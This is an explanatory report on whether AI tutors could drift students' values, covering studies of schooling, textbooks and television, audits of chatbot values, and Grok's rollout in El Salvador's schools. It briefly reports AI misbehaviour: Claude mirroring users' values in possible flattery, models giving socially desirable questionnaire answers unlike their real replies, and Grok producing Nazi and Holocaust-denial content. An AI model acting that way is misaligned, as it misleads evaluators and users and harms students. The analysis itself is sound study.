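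In the general population, self-enhancement and openness to change fell, while self-transcendence and conservation rose. Most of the change happened between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. Among people without higher education, average self-enhancement fell from 3.21 to 2.86 on a four-point scale. With a standard deviation of 0.48, that is a *d* of about 0.7 over 26 years, or just under 0.03 a year. Stability also increased with age. Correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.55 over two years in people's early twenties, and from 0.56 to 0.72 over four years in their forties.

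These averages moved nearly as fast as a typical value did among the Israeli teenagers, although the questionnaires differ too much for a precise comparison. On this evidence, adolescence differs from adulthood less in how fast the averages move than in how much students' rankings relative to one another change. The direction of change also differs, since power tends to rise in adolescence and self-enhancement tends to fall in adulthood. If a tutor made students lastingly more ambitious, their ambition might have fallen less than other people's by age 30.

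The activists' average rating of openness fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over ten years, then returned to 4.76 by the end of the study. Researchers who followed them for only three years during the decline could have predicted that it would continue steadily.

### Age, generation and the year of the survey

In a cross-sectional survey, researchers question people of different ages once, which is cheaper than following the same people for decades. But people of different ages also belong to different generations, so a single survey can't show whether differences in their values come from age or generation.

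In 2008, younger people in the Netherlands valued hedonism more than older people did, but the gap seems to reflect when they were born rather than a decline with age. The centred score for hedonism averaged 0.60 among people born between 1980 and 1992, and 0.08 among those born between 1925 and 1945. When Leijen and colleagues followed these people for 12 years, hedonism did not fall in any generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that it rose slightly as individuals aged.

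Following the same people removes this confusion but leaves another, because everyone in a panel grows older while the world around them changes. Researchers distinguish the effects of age, cohort (year of birth) and period (year of the survey), which are tied together by simple arithmetic:

age = year of survey − year of birth

Any two of age, birth year and survey year determine the third, so no statistical method can separate their steady trends without further assumptions. Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the differences between younger and older Dutch people to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most of them to age. Smallenbroek and Stanciu tried to limit the effects of survey year by leaving out 2020, when the pandemic began, and by adjusting for unemployment and economic growth. These steps are sensible, but they account for only a few of the things that changed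 in those years.

The same problem would affect a study of AI tutors. Suppose researchers follow one year group from 2024, when the students are 12, to 2030, when they are 18. They age six years while AI tutors spread through their schools, so a rise in achievement values could come from ageing or from the tutors. Comparing 18-year-olds in 2024 with 18-year-olds in 2030 would hold age constant, but the two groups would also have lived through different events.

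Panel studies can show how fast values usually change and at what ages, but they are much weaker evidence of what causes the change. For instance, the conservation score for the German general population came from two questions, one about having a happy partnership and one about having children. It may have risen largely because people in their late twenties and thirties were starting families. Daniel and Benish-Weisman suggest that schools' emphasis on personal results may strengthen self-promotion in adolescence, which is close to what people suspect AI tutors of doing. But all their participants were at school, so they had no comparison group.

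## What schools, teachers and television have done to values

A comparison group helps only if it resembles the other group in everything except the experience in question. People usually choose their courses, universities and television programmes, so those who had an experience often already differed from those who didn't. Researchers call this problem selection. It would arise with AI tutors if ambitious students used them more than others did.

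The closest precedents for AI tutors are cases in which people spent months or years with a teacher, a textbook or a medium such as television. There are several ways to separate influence from selection here, but most researchers measured attitudes or behaviour instead of values. *Primary school teachers explain how they promote values to their pupils* (2024) notes that very few studies have examined how schools shape children's values.

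### Does economics make students selfish?

Most models in undergraduate economics textbooks assume that people care only about their own gain. Students could absorb that assumption even if no lecturer recommended selfishness, so economics courses are a good place to look for a hidden curriculum.

Economics students tend to be less generous than others. The psychologist Adam Grant describes a study of over 28,000 students in Switzerland. Of those studying economics, 62% had donated at least once to support needy students, compared with 69% of those in other subjects. But among first-year students who had not yet attended a lecture, 71% of those who had chosen economics gave money, compared with 75% of the rest. More than half of the gap existed before the teaching started. The remainder could be an effect of teaching, or less generous students could be more likely to stay in economics.

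Girardi (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, describes an attempt to separate the two explanations. With three colleagues, Girardi recruited 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Some were taking one of four courses in intermediate microeconomics, and the others were taking a course in nutrition. At the beginning and end of the semester, all of them played games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much to give away. They also answered questions about policy. The researchers then compared how much the two groups had changed, a method known as difference in differences:

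effect of the course = change among economics students − change among nutrition students

Suppose the economics students give away $3.00 out of $10 in September and $2.80 in December, while the nutrition students give $3.50 and then $3.30. The economics students are less generous both times, but each group's giving falls by 20 cents, so the estimated effect is zero. The method removes any difference that existed at the start. It assumes the two groups would have changed equally if neither had studied economics.

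*Does studying economics make you more self-centred?* (King's College London, 2024) compared economics students with nutrition students over a semester. The economics students started out slightly less generous, slightly further to the right and much more favourable to markets, but they changed about as much as the nutrition students did. The economics course had almost no effect on altruism or reciprocity, whether or not it taught models in which people care about others. The one exception was that economics students became less opposed to a highly restrictive statement about immigration, but that result came from a single question and did not hold up when the researchers measured policy preferences in other ways.

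A much shorter lesson has had a larger effect. In a laboratory experiment, Ifcher and Zarghamee gave randomly chosen participants a brief economics lesson that included the assumption of self-interest and some strategic reasoning. These participants then behaved more like purely self-interested players in three games. Random assignment rules out selection, so the lesson must have caused the change. Both findings can be true if the lesson activated self-interest for a few minutes, or simply taught participants how economists play such games, and neither effect persists in ordinary student life.

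Girardi's null result has limits. *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2023), a blog post about the study, points out that the Amherst department is known among economists for its unorthodox approach, so it may attract students whom standard models would not sway, and its lecturers may teach those models differently. The study also covered only one semester, a short time, and with 207 students it could have detected a large effect but not one as small as the yearly change in a typical value during adolescence (a *d* of about 0.03).

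### What university does

The best-known study of long exposure to a new environment began in the 1930s at Bennington College, a recently founded women's college in Vermont. Most of its students came from wealthy, conservative families, but most of its teachers supported President Roosevelt's reforms. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb surveyed the students' political attitudes over their years at the college. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, compared with only about 15% of third- and fourth-year students.

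Newcomb and others traced the same women in the 1960s and again in the 1980s. The plan for the later follow-up, described in a grant record on Grantome, was to telephone about 400 surviving participants and link their answers to the earlier surveys. The women were still more liberal, on the whole, than others of similar age and education. Newcomb thought their attitudes had lasted partly because they chose husbands and friends who shared them. This is some of the longest-term evidence that a change during education can persist, but the study had no comparison group of similar students who went elsewhere. The women had also chosen an experimental college and attended it while the Depression was changing politics across the country.

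Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, dealt with selection by comparing British siblings. Siblings who grew up together had the same parental education, income and outlook, including aspects that no questionnaire captures. If university itself makes people more liberal, graduates should be more liberal than their siblings without degrees. Simon measured attitudes to gender roles, the environment and the economy on scales from 1 to 5, mostly when people were in their twenties. The table shows the differences between graduates and non-graduates, with positive numbers meaning that graduates were more liberal or left-wing.

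| Comparison | Gender roles | Environment | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates and non-graduates | +0.43 | +0.37 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted for background and occupation | +0.19 | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Also adjusted for attitudes before university | +0.18 | +0.14 | −0.05 |
| Siblings | +0.05 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

The gap on gender roles shrank by almost nine-tenths between the first row and the last. But the last row is imprecise because it relies on only 1,278 people for gender roles and fewer for the other two attitudes. The 95% confidence interval for gender roles runs from about −0.08 to +0.18, so the data are compatible with no effect and, just barely, with the estimate in the row above. Simon argues that the effect is small but real, because it would have been statistically significant in a larger sample, but this assumes that a larger sample would have produced the same estimate.

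In *Does university make you more liberal?*, Scott (2022) compared people with their own earlier selves. The participants were born in Britain in one week of April 1970 and answered questions about politics at 16, 26, 30 and 42. Scott measured how much people's answers changed after they got a degree and subtracted the change among people without one. Anything constant about a person, such as their parents' education, cancels out.

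Getting a degree reduced authoritarianism by about 0.3 standard deviations and racial prejudice by about 0.15. It also moved people to the right on economics by at least 0.15. Scott calls these political values, but many of the questions concern specific issues, such as the death penalty, and measure something closer to attitudes. The effect on authoritarianism is somewhat larger than the three-year rise in power values among Israeli teenagers. It had appeared by age 26, and the estimates suggest it then stayed fairly stable into people's forties.

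Scott may have found larger effects partly because Scott measured everything that follows from a degree, including a better-paid job, a move to a city and new friends, while Simon adjusted for occupation to isolate the direct effect of studying. Comparing people with their earlier selves doesn't remove the effects of such changes. Scott also cites a Swiss study of this kind, by Lancee and Sarrasin, in which people's attitudes to immigrants hardly changed as they moved through the education system, although only 7% of the sample went to university.

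The effect of university also depends on when people attend. In *Clarifying the Diploma Divide*, Prinzing and Vazquez found that American students in the mid-1990s did not identify as more left-leaning by the end of college, but later students increasingly did. Dolan (2026), in *The diploma divide is real*, reports that their data covered 361,704 undergraduates at 740 institutions, who placed themselves on a five-point scale in their first and final years. About 58% gave the same answer both times. Students of English and the arts moved furthest left, while business and engineering students moved right. Prinzing and Vazquez had no comparison group of young people outside college, so some of this movement could be a normal part of growing older.

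Students who arrived as conservatives tended to move left, and those who arrived as liberals moved slightly right. Some of that would happen even if nobody's politics changed, because people who give an extreme answer partly by chance usually give a more moderate one next time (regression to the mean). *Why College Students Drift Left* (2020) attributes most of the movement in students' political identities to regression to the mean, but finds a more uniform leftward shift on several issues. Here too, people changed their views on issues more readily than their political identities.

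The politics of a student's home can also matter. Broćić and Miles (2021), in *College and the “Culture War”*, studied American students' moral attitudes. Among students from conservative homes, studying the humanities, arts or social sciences had no statistically significant effect on support for updating moral principles as society changes. Among students from liberal homes, it had no significant effect on moral relativism. An average across all students could hide differences like these.

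### Professors or other students?

If university changes students, teachers are only one possible cause. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, tested the common claim that left-leaning professors convert their students. They found that across 33 leading American state universities, on average 41% of teaching staff were Democrats and 12% were Republicans. They then linked students' course records at one of these universities to surveys and voter records. The share of students who called themselves liberal rose from 61% early in college to 69% later, and students in every subject shifted left.

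Liberal students took more courses from Democratic instructors, and students who became more liberal during college then began to choose more Democratic instructors. A simple comparison would therefore have made those instructors look influential even if they had no effect. Baum and colleagues instead compared students who took the same course in terms when different people taught it, since students rarely time a required course around the lecturer's politics.

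Taking about three more courses with Democratic instructors lowered a student's chance of being a Democrat at the end of college by 0.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out an increase of more than about half a percentage point. In the humanities and social sciences, taking more courses with Democratic instructors slightly raised the chance of being a Republican, mainly among students who arrived as conservatives, but this result depended on which students the researchers included.

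Course content may explain why professors had so little influence. Democratic instructors were no more likely than others teaching the same course to assign textbooks on liberal topics. These topics became more common in a department when more liberal students enrolled, so students seem to have influenced the curriculum more than the other way around.

Other students did have some influence. Baum and colleagues found that having more liberal classmates slightly increased a student's chance of becoming a Democrat. Logan Strother and colleagues studied students whose college had assigned them a roommate, PsyPost reports. Those with a roommate of different political beliefs tended to move towards the roommate's views by the end of the year. At Bennington, Newcomb observed that the most admired students were among the most liberal, and that students who remained close to their families changed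 less. A new student there could gain friends by changing her politics, a reward that an AI tutor can't offer.

### A new textbook in China

The people in all these studies chose to be where they were. School pupils usually don't choose their textbooks. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government replaced the ones used in high schools, with stated aims that included giving students "a correct worldview". Provinces switched in different years. Within a province, the last students to enter high school before the switch used the old books for all three years, while those who entered a year later used the new ones.

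Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (*Curriculum and ideology*, 2017) used this timetable to measure the effect of a new politics textbook. They surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Suppose one province switched in 2008 and another in 2009. Students who started in 2007 used the old book in both provinces, but students who started in 2008 used the new book only in the first. If average trust in officials rose between those two year groups by 0.3 points in the first province and 0.1 in the second, the estimated effect of the book is 0.2 points. The subtraction removes permanent differences between provinces and changes that affected a whole year group nationwide.

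The textbook changed many of the attitudes the government had targeted, usually by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Students who had used it trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and saw China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits. Trust in local officials rose more than most measures, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

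The government did not shift every attitude it targeted. Students' sense of national identity did not change significantly. Their support for protecting the environment, which the government wanted to increase, fell, though not significantly, perhaps because they saw it as a threat to economic growth. The evidence on behaviour was also mixed. Students who had used the new book were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, but no more likely to vote, join political groups or work with classmates from ethnic minorities.

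Students might have been repeating what they had learned for an exam, so Cantoni and colleagues asked for opinions in a form that exams did not use, such as ratings of how much they trusted the police. Under both curricula, the most common answer about local government was the middle one. The new book moved many students from the lower answers to the one just above the middle, which doesn't look like memorising a correct response. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not rise, so the book had not simply made students more trusting.

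Students reported that teaching methods barely changed, which suggests that the content of the book was enough to shift attitudes. The effect also lasted for a while, as students who had finished with the textbook almost three years before the survey differed from users of the old book about as much as recent school-leavers did. But Peking University admits some of the best students in the country, who had probably learned the book unusually well. Only 18.6% of those invited completed the main survey. A smaller follow-up, in which 78% responded, found similar results on most outcomes.

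The Chinese textbook is strong evidence that years of the same material can shift a whole group's attitudes. It is weaker evidence about value drift, because the textbook was written to persuade and because trust in officials is an attitude, which can rise without a student's priorities changing.

### Principals and classmates

*The Role of School Principals in Shaping Children's Values* (Berson and Oreg, 2016) measured children's values directly, using data from 252 school principals, 3,658 teachers and 49,401 schoolchildren. The children's values became more similar to their principal's over time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *School Principals Shape Students' Values Via School Climate*.

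Few pupils talk to their principal often, so any influence must be mostly indirect. Berson and Oreg found that principals' values were related to the school's climate (its general atmosphere and expectations), and that the climate was related to changes in the children's values. A principal who cares about achievement might, for instance, give more prizes. Children also became more like their principal in how they rated the conservation values of tradition, conformity and security, but the school's climate didn't account for this. Berson and Oreg suggest that principals may hire teachers who share these values.

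Following the same children over time rules out the simplest form of selection, in which pupils with certain values end up at certain schools and never change. It can't rule out the possibility that parents choose a school that matches their values and keep encouraging those values at home. The children would then grow more like the principal because they were growing more like their parents, whose values the principal shared. The study had no outside event, like the Chinese reform, that changed some schools and left others alone.

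The influence of classmates' values is also hard to isolate. *The Contribution of Peer Values to Children's Values and Behavior*, by Benish-Weisman, Oreg and Berson, followed 15,008 children in grades 3 to 9. The more a child's peers valued something, the more that value tended to strengthen in the child. For every group of values except self-transcendence, this was also related to how teachers said the children behaved. Children in one class influence each other, but they also share a teacher and often a neighbourhood, and a change in either could affect all their values at once.

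These studies make it plausible that a child's surroundings at school affect their values as well as their opinions. However, they cannot show how much of the change those surroundings caused, whereas the studies of textbooks and professors could estimate this for attitudes.

### What television changed

Television resembles an AI tutor in that a few producers decide what millions of people see. It also provides one of the best examples of unintended influence. From the 1960s, the Brazilian network Globo extended its signal across the country and broadcast popular soap operas every evening. Most of the leading female characters had no children or only one, while real families were much larger.

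The economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea compared areas that received Globo's signal at different times. In areas with Globo, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about 5% lower, and the effect was strongest among poorer women. Parents there were also more likely to name babies after soap opera characters, which suggests that the programmes themselves had an effect beyond that of having a television. The researchers measured behaviour rather than values. Women might have had fewer children because they came to value independence more, or because the programmes showed them that a small family was possible and respectable, which would require no change in values.

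According to George Gerbner's cultivation theory, people who watch a lot of television come to see the world as television portrays it. For instance, heavy viewers may think violent crime is more common than it is. In a 2021 meta-analysis of five decades of research on the theory, Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan found an average correlation of about 0.1 between viewing and beliefs or attitudes like those on television. If viewing caused all of that correlation, it would explain about 1% of the variation in those beliefs and attitudes between people. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so part of the correlation could exist because people's attitudes affect how much they watch. People who are afraid of crime may stay at home and watch more television.

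Political broadcasting can be compared with schools more directly. Cantoni and colleagues calculated persuasion rates for the Chinese textbook. A persuasion rate is the share of people who adopt a view after exposure, among those who would not otherwise have held it. If 50 of 100 students would have distrusted officials without the textbook, a rate of 8% means that four of those 50 came to trust them. The median rate across all the questions was 8%, and for more than a quarter of the questions the rate was above 20%. Earlier studies had estimated rates of 3% to 8% for the American channel Fox News and 4% to 5% for Serbian radio heard in Croatia. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that textbooks may persuade more because students study them intensively and at an impressionable age.

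### How far the precedents apply to an AI tutor

A tutor works with one student at a time and adapts to her, as a good teacher does. Baum and colleagues' results on professors suggest that a teacher's own leanings may have little effect when the course stays the same and students choose much of what they read. Students choose even more of what they discuss with a tutor. But the study compared instructors with one another, so it could not detect any influence that all of them shared. Likewise, if two similar tutors favoured achievement equally, comparing their students would not show how much the students' values had changed.

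A tutor also resembles a textbook because it brings the same defaults to everyone who uses it, so even an effect as small as the Chinese textbook's could matter to a society. If a tutor raised self-enhancement by 0.15 standard deviations in a country with a million students, about 60,000 more would score above the old average, although few parents would notice a change in their own child. The Chinese students, however, spent three years on material about politics and had to learn it for an exam. Most of what a tutor writes is about fractions or essay structure, and two students who use the same tutor may read almost nothing in common. The soap operas are closer in that nobody designed them to persuade, but they gave viewers characters to admire and follow for months, which maths explanations do not.

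Teachers and textbooks can't change everywhere overnight. China needed six years to bring its new textbooks to almost every province, and each student used one version throughout high school. A company can change its AI tutor for all users in a single update, so a student who starts at 11 may have used dozens of versions by 18. If those versions pushed values in different directions, their influence could cancel out, since lasting change usually requires consistent cues. If they all pushed in the same direction, the company could correct the problem faster than any ministry could reprint a textbook, but only if somebody noticed it. However, when an update reaches every student on the same day, nobody is left using the old version for comparison. Cantoni and colleagues could measure the effect of China's new textbooks only because some provinces were still using the old ones.

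## What values AI tutors express

An AI tutor can move students towards particular values only if its answers favour some values over others. Researchers call these the values a model expresses, though it may not have values in the way a person does. They can give models questionnaires or dilemmas and score their choices, which allows comparisons because every model gets the same questions. They can also collect real conversations and classify the values in the model's replies, which shows what users actually read. Most of this research covers general chatbots, which many students use for study, rather than tutors made for schools.

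### Surveys and dilemmas

When researchers give commercial models surveys designed for people, the models tend to answer like people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five GPT models' answers with nationally representative surveys. All five gave answers similar to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the later models closer to that country's answers in 71% to 81% of cases, but some of the Western lean remained.

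*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) had models answer as a "typical person" and placed their answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by how traditional or secular their people are and by whether those people put security or self-expression first. The models' answers were among those of the Catholic European countries.

Part of the lean may come from later training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they like. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* argues that if most raters come from WEIRD countries, the model picks up their assumptions. It cites Rozado, who found that most chatbots gave left-leaning answers to political tests, while the same kinds of model were closer to neutral before this training.

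Rahman and colleagues suggest that a Western lean could explain why chatbots from three companies all moved people towards self-enhancement and openness, since Western samples give more weight to autonomy and achievement. But Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval* that positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map don't translate directly into Schwartz's values. The map's category of self-expression includes independence, which belongs to openness, and tolerance, which belongs to self-transcendence. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured came mainly from self-enhancement, so the Western lean explains it only in part.

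Dilemmas show more directly what a model does when values conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues randomly paired values from a list of more than 3,000 and had AI models write requests in which the paired values conflict. One request asks for a story that makes shoplifting by 14-year-olds exciting, without a moral. They gave over 300,000 such requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model then scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

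On more than 70,000 of the requests, most of the models differed substantially. Claude models prioritised ethical responsibility most consistently, Google's Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. If the girl with the tutor asked whether to miss her friend's birthday the night before an exam, a model that favours efficiency might send her a revision timetable, while one that emphasises emotional depth might respond with a question about how her friend would feel. The companies differed less clearly on personal growth and social justice.

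Even models from the same company can differ. Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus scored at least three points apart on 9,245 of the requests that Zhang and colleagues selected for closer study. But the requests were meant to bring out differences, so this count doesn't show how often two tutors would differ over ordinary homework.

### Can a questionnaire measure a model?

One objection to these audits is that a model's answers depend on how researchers ask the questions. Some models tend to choose the option with a particular letter, regardless of its content. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same position in a list up to 92% of the time. Researchers can cancel out this bias by asking each question again with the options swapped, but they can't remove every effect of wording. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen earlier tests of models'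 values, and only three reported statistics on how repeatable their results were.

Rahman and colleagues gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible options and counted how often each model chose, for example, the more secular one. They varied the topic and the model's role, and gave eleven of the models a Russian translation as well. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. Suppose one model chooses the secular option 70% of the time as a teacher and 50% as a manager, while another chooses it 60% and 40%. Neither model has a single correct score, but the first is more secular in both roles. Rahman and colleagues also cite studies in which some of the values models emphasised persisted through paraphrasing, translation and changes of persona.

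These responses answer the objection about wording fairly well. A harder problem is that a questionnaire made for people may not predict what a model writes when someone asks it for help. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this on eight models with publicly available weights. The models completed two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. For each of 104 everyday queries, the researchers then calculated how likely each model was to produce each of five possible replies. Earlier work had linked many of these replies to Schwartz's values by asking 681 people how closely each reply matched their own thinking.

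The two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. Either questionnaire correlated with the likely replies at only about 0.3, ranging from 0.72 for one model to slightly below zero for another. Song and colleagues think models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and give the socially desirable answer. When the researchers disguised the items, the models answered less consistently. The questionnaires did predict which replies people identified with, so flaws in the replies don't fully explain the weak correlation.

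In all eight models, power ranked higher in the likely replies than in the longer questionnaire. A tutor could therefore appear to place little weight on power in an audit and still give more weight to status in its advice. The method is limited because it measures preferences only among replies that the researchers supplied.

Song and colleagues also told the models to answer as people of different ages or backgrounds. The models' questionnaire answers changed much as real people's do, but their likely replies did not. If the same is true of nationality, telling a tutor that its students live in El Salvador could improve its questionnaire answers without changing the advice it gives them.

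### Values in real conversations

The largest study of the second kind, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), analysed conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 instead of using questionnaires. From a random sample of 700,000, it kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer required interpretation rather than mainly facts.

To protect privacy, another copy of Claude, rather than a person, read the conversations and labelled the values in each one, including values that Claude implied through its choices. For example, when a user complains that a job doesn't suit them, Claude might suggest reshaping the role, which could be labelled "personal agency", or using the job to build new skills, which could be labelled "professional growth". People who checked a sample of the labels judged 98.8% of them accurate.

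The process produced 3,307 different values, but a few were much more common than the rest. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9%, transparency in 17.4%, clarity in 16.6% and thoroughness in 14.3%. Most of these are standards for doing a job well, which Schwartz's theory would not count as basic values, so a student who learned from Claude to value clarity would not have changed her basic values. All of Schwartz's values had some equivalent on the list, though most values on the list appeared rarely.

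The values Claude expressed depended on the task. It tended to express "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" in advice about relationships, "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics, and "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial events. Accuracy would matter in the essay about the Luddites, but it would not settle whether cheap cloth matters more than a weaver's livelihood. A tutor might favour one side through the facts it chose to mention, and a label such as "historical accuracy" would not show which side.

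Huang and colleagues also recorded how Claude responded to values that users expressed. The table gives each type of response as a share of all conversations in the study. The examples are invented, and show how a tutor might respond to a student who says she will skip her friend's birthday because her grade comes first. In the remaining conversations, the user expressed no clear values.

| Response | Share | Example |
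|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | praises her ambition and plans the evening around it |
| Mild support | 14.5% | helps her plan the evening |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | notes that the grade matters to her and moves on |
| Reframing | 6.6% | asks whether she is worried about letting someone down |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | suggests that an hour at the party might be worth it |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | argues that she should go |

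Claude supported users' values about eight times as often as it resisted them. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted something harmful, so a student with ordinary ambitions would rarely encounter it. When users expressed a value, Claude repeated that value in 20.1% of exchanges where it was supportive, 15.3% where it reframed the user's concern, and 1.2% where it strongly resisted.

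We would expect mirroring if tutors anchor or amplify the values students already have. But one in five is not a high rate, and some of the matches must be trivial, as when a user asks for clarity and gets it. The labels also don't show who raised a value first. Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring is a reasonable response to users or a form of flattery.

Using Claude to label its own conversations may have introduced bias. For instance, its training emphasises helpfulness, so it may label its replies as helpful too readily. The study also covered one week of one company's traffic, mostly with a model that Anthropic has since replaced. The study is still the best evidence here about what users actually read.

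### How often schoolwork raises contested values

Researchers have mostly used logs of educational chatbots to study questions other than what values the chatbots express. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) analyses 17,407 messages exchanged with chatbots that 87 higher-education educators built during a course. It compares the educators' own tests with how people later used the chatbots. The users were adults at colleges, including staff and students, so the logs provide little evidence about 12-year-olds.

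*Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) checks chatbots' replies against the settings that teachers chose. It scores whether each reply answered the message, served the chatbot's purpose, followed its rules and kept to its persona. The scores don't measure how often a tutor mentions grades, so a tutor that did so in every conversation could still get full marks.

There seems to be no good estimate of how often schoolwork raises contested values, though it probably depends heavily on the subject. In Huang and colleagues' sample, 44% of conversations required interpretation, but that includes marketing copy and fiction, and interpreting something doesn't require taking sides on it.

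The share of tutoring conversations that involve a contested choice between values matters a great deal for value drift. The girl with the tutor has about a thousand conversations with it in seven years. If 2% of them involve such a choice, that is 20 conversations, or about three a year, which is probably too few to provide the steady cues that lasting change usually requires. If the share is 20%, that is 200 conversations, or nearly one a week during term, and it would matter whether the tutor leans the same way each time. Neither figure includes the hidden curriculum.

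### Grok in El Salvador's schools

An audit describes a model only as it was when researchers tested it. A company can later retrain the model, replace it or rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, and any of these can change the values the tutor expresses. Having a model play a different role was enough to change the scores that Didenko and colleagues measured, and two Claude 4 models often disagreed with each other. A school that approved one version of a tutor therefore can't assume that the next version is also acceptable.

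Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced racist and Nazi content before xAI agreed to supply it to schools, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education*. NDTV reports that French authorities were investigating alleged Holocaust denial after Grok posted about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. These incidents show that a popular chatbot can express views no school would accept, though they don't show that xAI wanted such output or that a particular update caused it. An update could remove such views or add subtler ones.

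In December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would put Grok into more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador within two years, for over a million students. The company promised tutoring that follows the national curriculum and adapts to each student. The government would help develop the system, so xAI would not be the only influence on what the tutor expresses. According to The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025), President Nayib Bukele's changes to education also include rules on courtesy and a ban on inclusive language in state schools.

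The programme has grown quickly, but it is hard to tell how much of it uses Grok. In September 2026, Bukele said that AI tutors had spread from 171 pilot schools to more than 1,000, about a fifth of xAI's target (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). He expected the programme to reach every public school within 18 months, by about March 2028. In October, *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026) reported that the programme aimed to reach about 500,000 students, half the number in xAI's announcement.

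Grok is also only one of the suppliers. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names two others, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. Musk wrote in August 2026 that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador" but gave no figures (Martínez, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*, 2026). The 1,000 schools are therefore those in the wider reform, and an unknown number of them use Grok.

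Bukele has celebrated test results from the pilot that were similar to German and Swedish averages. These results can't be credited to Grok alone, because the pilot also included teacher training and new materials. It had run for little more than a year by September 2026, so it began before the deal with xAI. The tests covered reading, mathematics and science, so they would not have detected a change in students' values.

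### Why shared defaults matter

Other governments are making similar arrangements. Microsoft plans to give over 200,000 students and teachers in the United Arab Emirates AI tools and training, and 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan are to get a version of ChatGPT (Singer, 2026). When so many people use the same few models, a model's defaults (what it does unless asked to do otherwise) reach far more students than any teacher's habits do.

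Teachers have leanings too, but theirs partly cancel out. Suppose a country has 10,000 teachers with equal numbers of students, and each teacher shifts their students' achievement values up or down at random, typically by 0.1 standard deviations. The average shift across the country would typically be:

0.1 ÷ √10,000 = 0.001

If every student instead had the same tutor with a lean of 0.1, the national average would move by 0.1, a hundred times as far. Each student's values would change no more than a teacher might have changed them. Real teachers share a culture and a curriculum, so their leanings cancel out less than in this example, but they still vary more than the leanings of copies of one model.

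A small shift in the average also has a larger proportional effect at the extremes. If scores for how much students value achievement follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of students are more than two standard deviations above the average. After a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, about 2.9% would be above the same point, roughly a quarter more. In a country with a million students, that is roughly 6,000 more teenagers who put an unusually high value on achievement.

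These calculations assume that the tutor shifts every student's values in the same direction instead of amplifying the values each already has. Using several suppliers, as El Salvador does, could also help, but only where their models lean in different directions. Grok's preference for efficiency might offset another model's emphasis on emotional depth, but any Western lean the two models share would remain. That lean would probably matter more in El Salvador than in the Netherlands, where the tutor's default values are closer to what students already hear at home.

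## How much students use AI tutors and what trials have measured

A tutor's defaults can influence only the students who use it. Recent surveys give an idea of how typical the girl's four conversations a week with her tutor are, although most measure how often students use AI and not how long they spend on it.

### How often students use AI for schoolwork

The largest survey is part of PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the test in 2025. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least once a week to help them learn. *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the same results, reports that about one in five use AI for schoolwork almost every day. Another 14% never or almost never use it to learn, research a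 topic, draft an assignment or summarise a text.

A student who uses a chatbot once a week has about 36 sessions in a school year, or about 250 between the ages of 11 and 18. The girl with the tutor has four times as many, so her use is closer to that of daily users than to that of the typical 15-year-old. The students answered the survey in 2025, and use may have grown since.

Surveys of whether students have ever used AI produce higher figures but are less informative about how much they use it. In Estonia, 90% of upper-secondary students had used AI for study by early 2024, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. Yet the OECD says students in Estonia use AI for schoolwork relatively rarely. Both can be true if nearly everyone has tried it but few use it every day.

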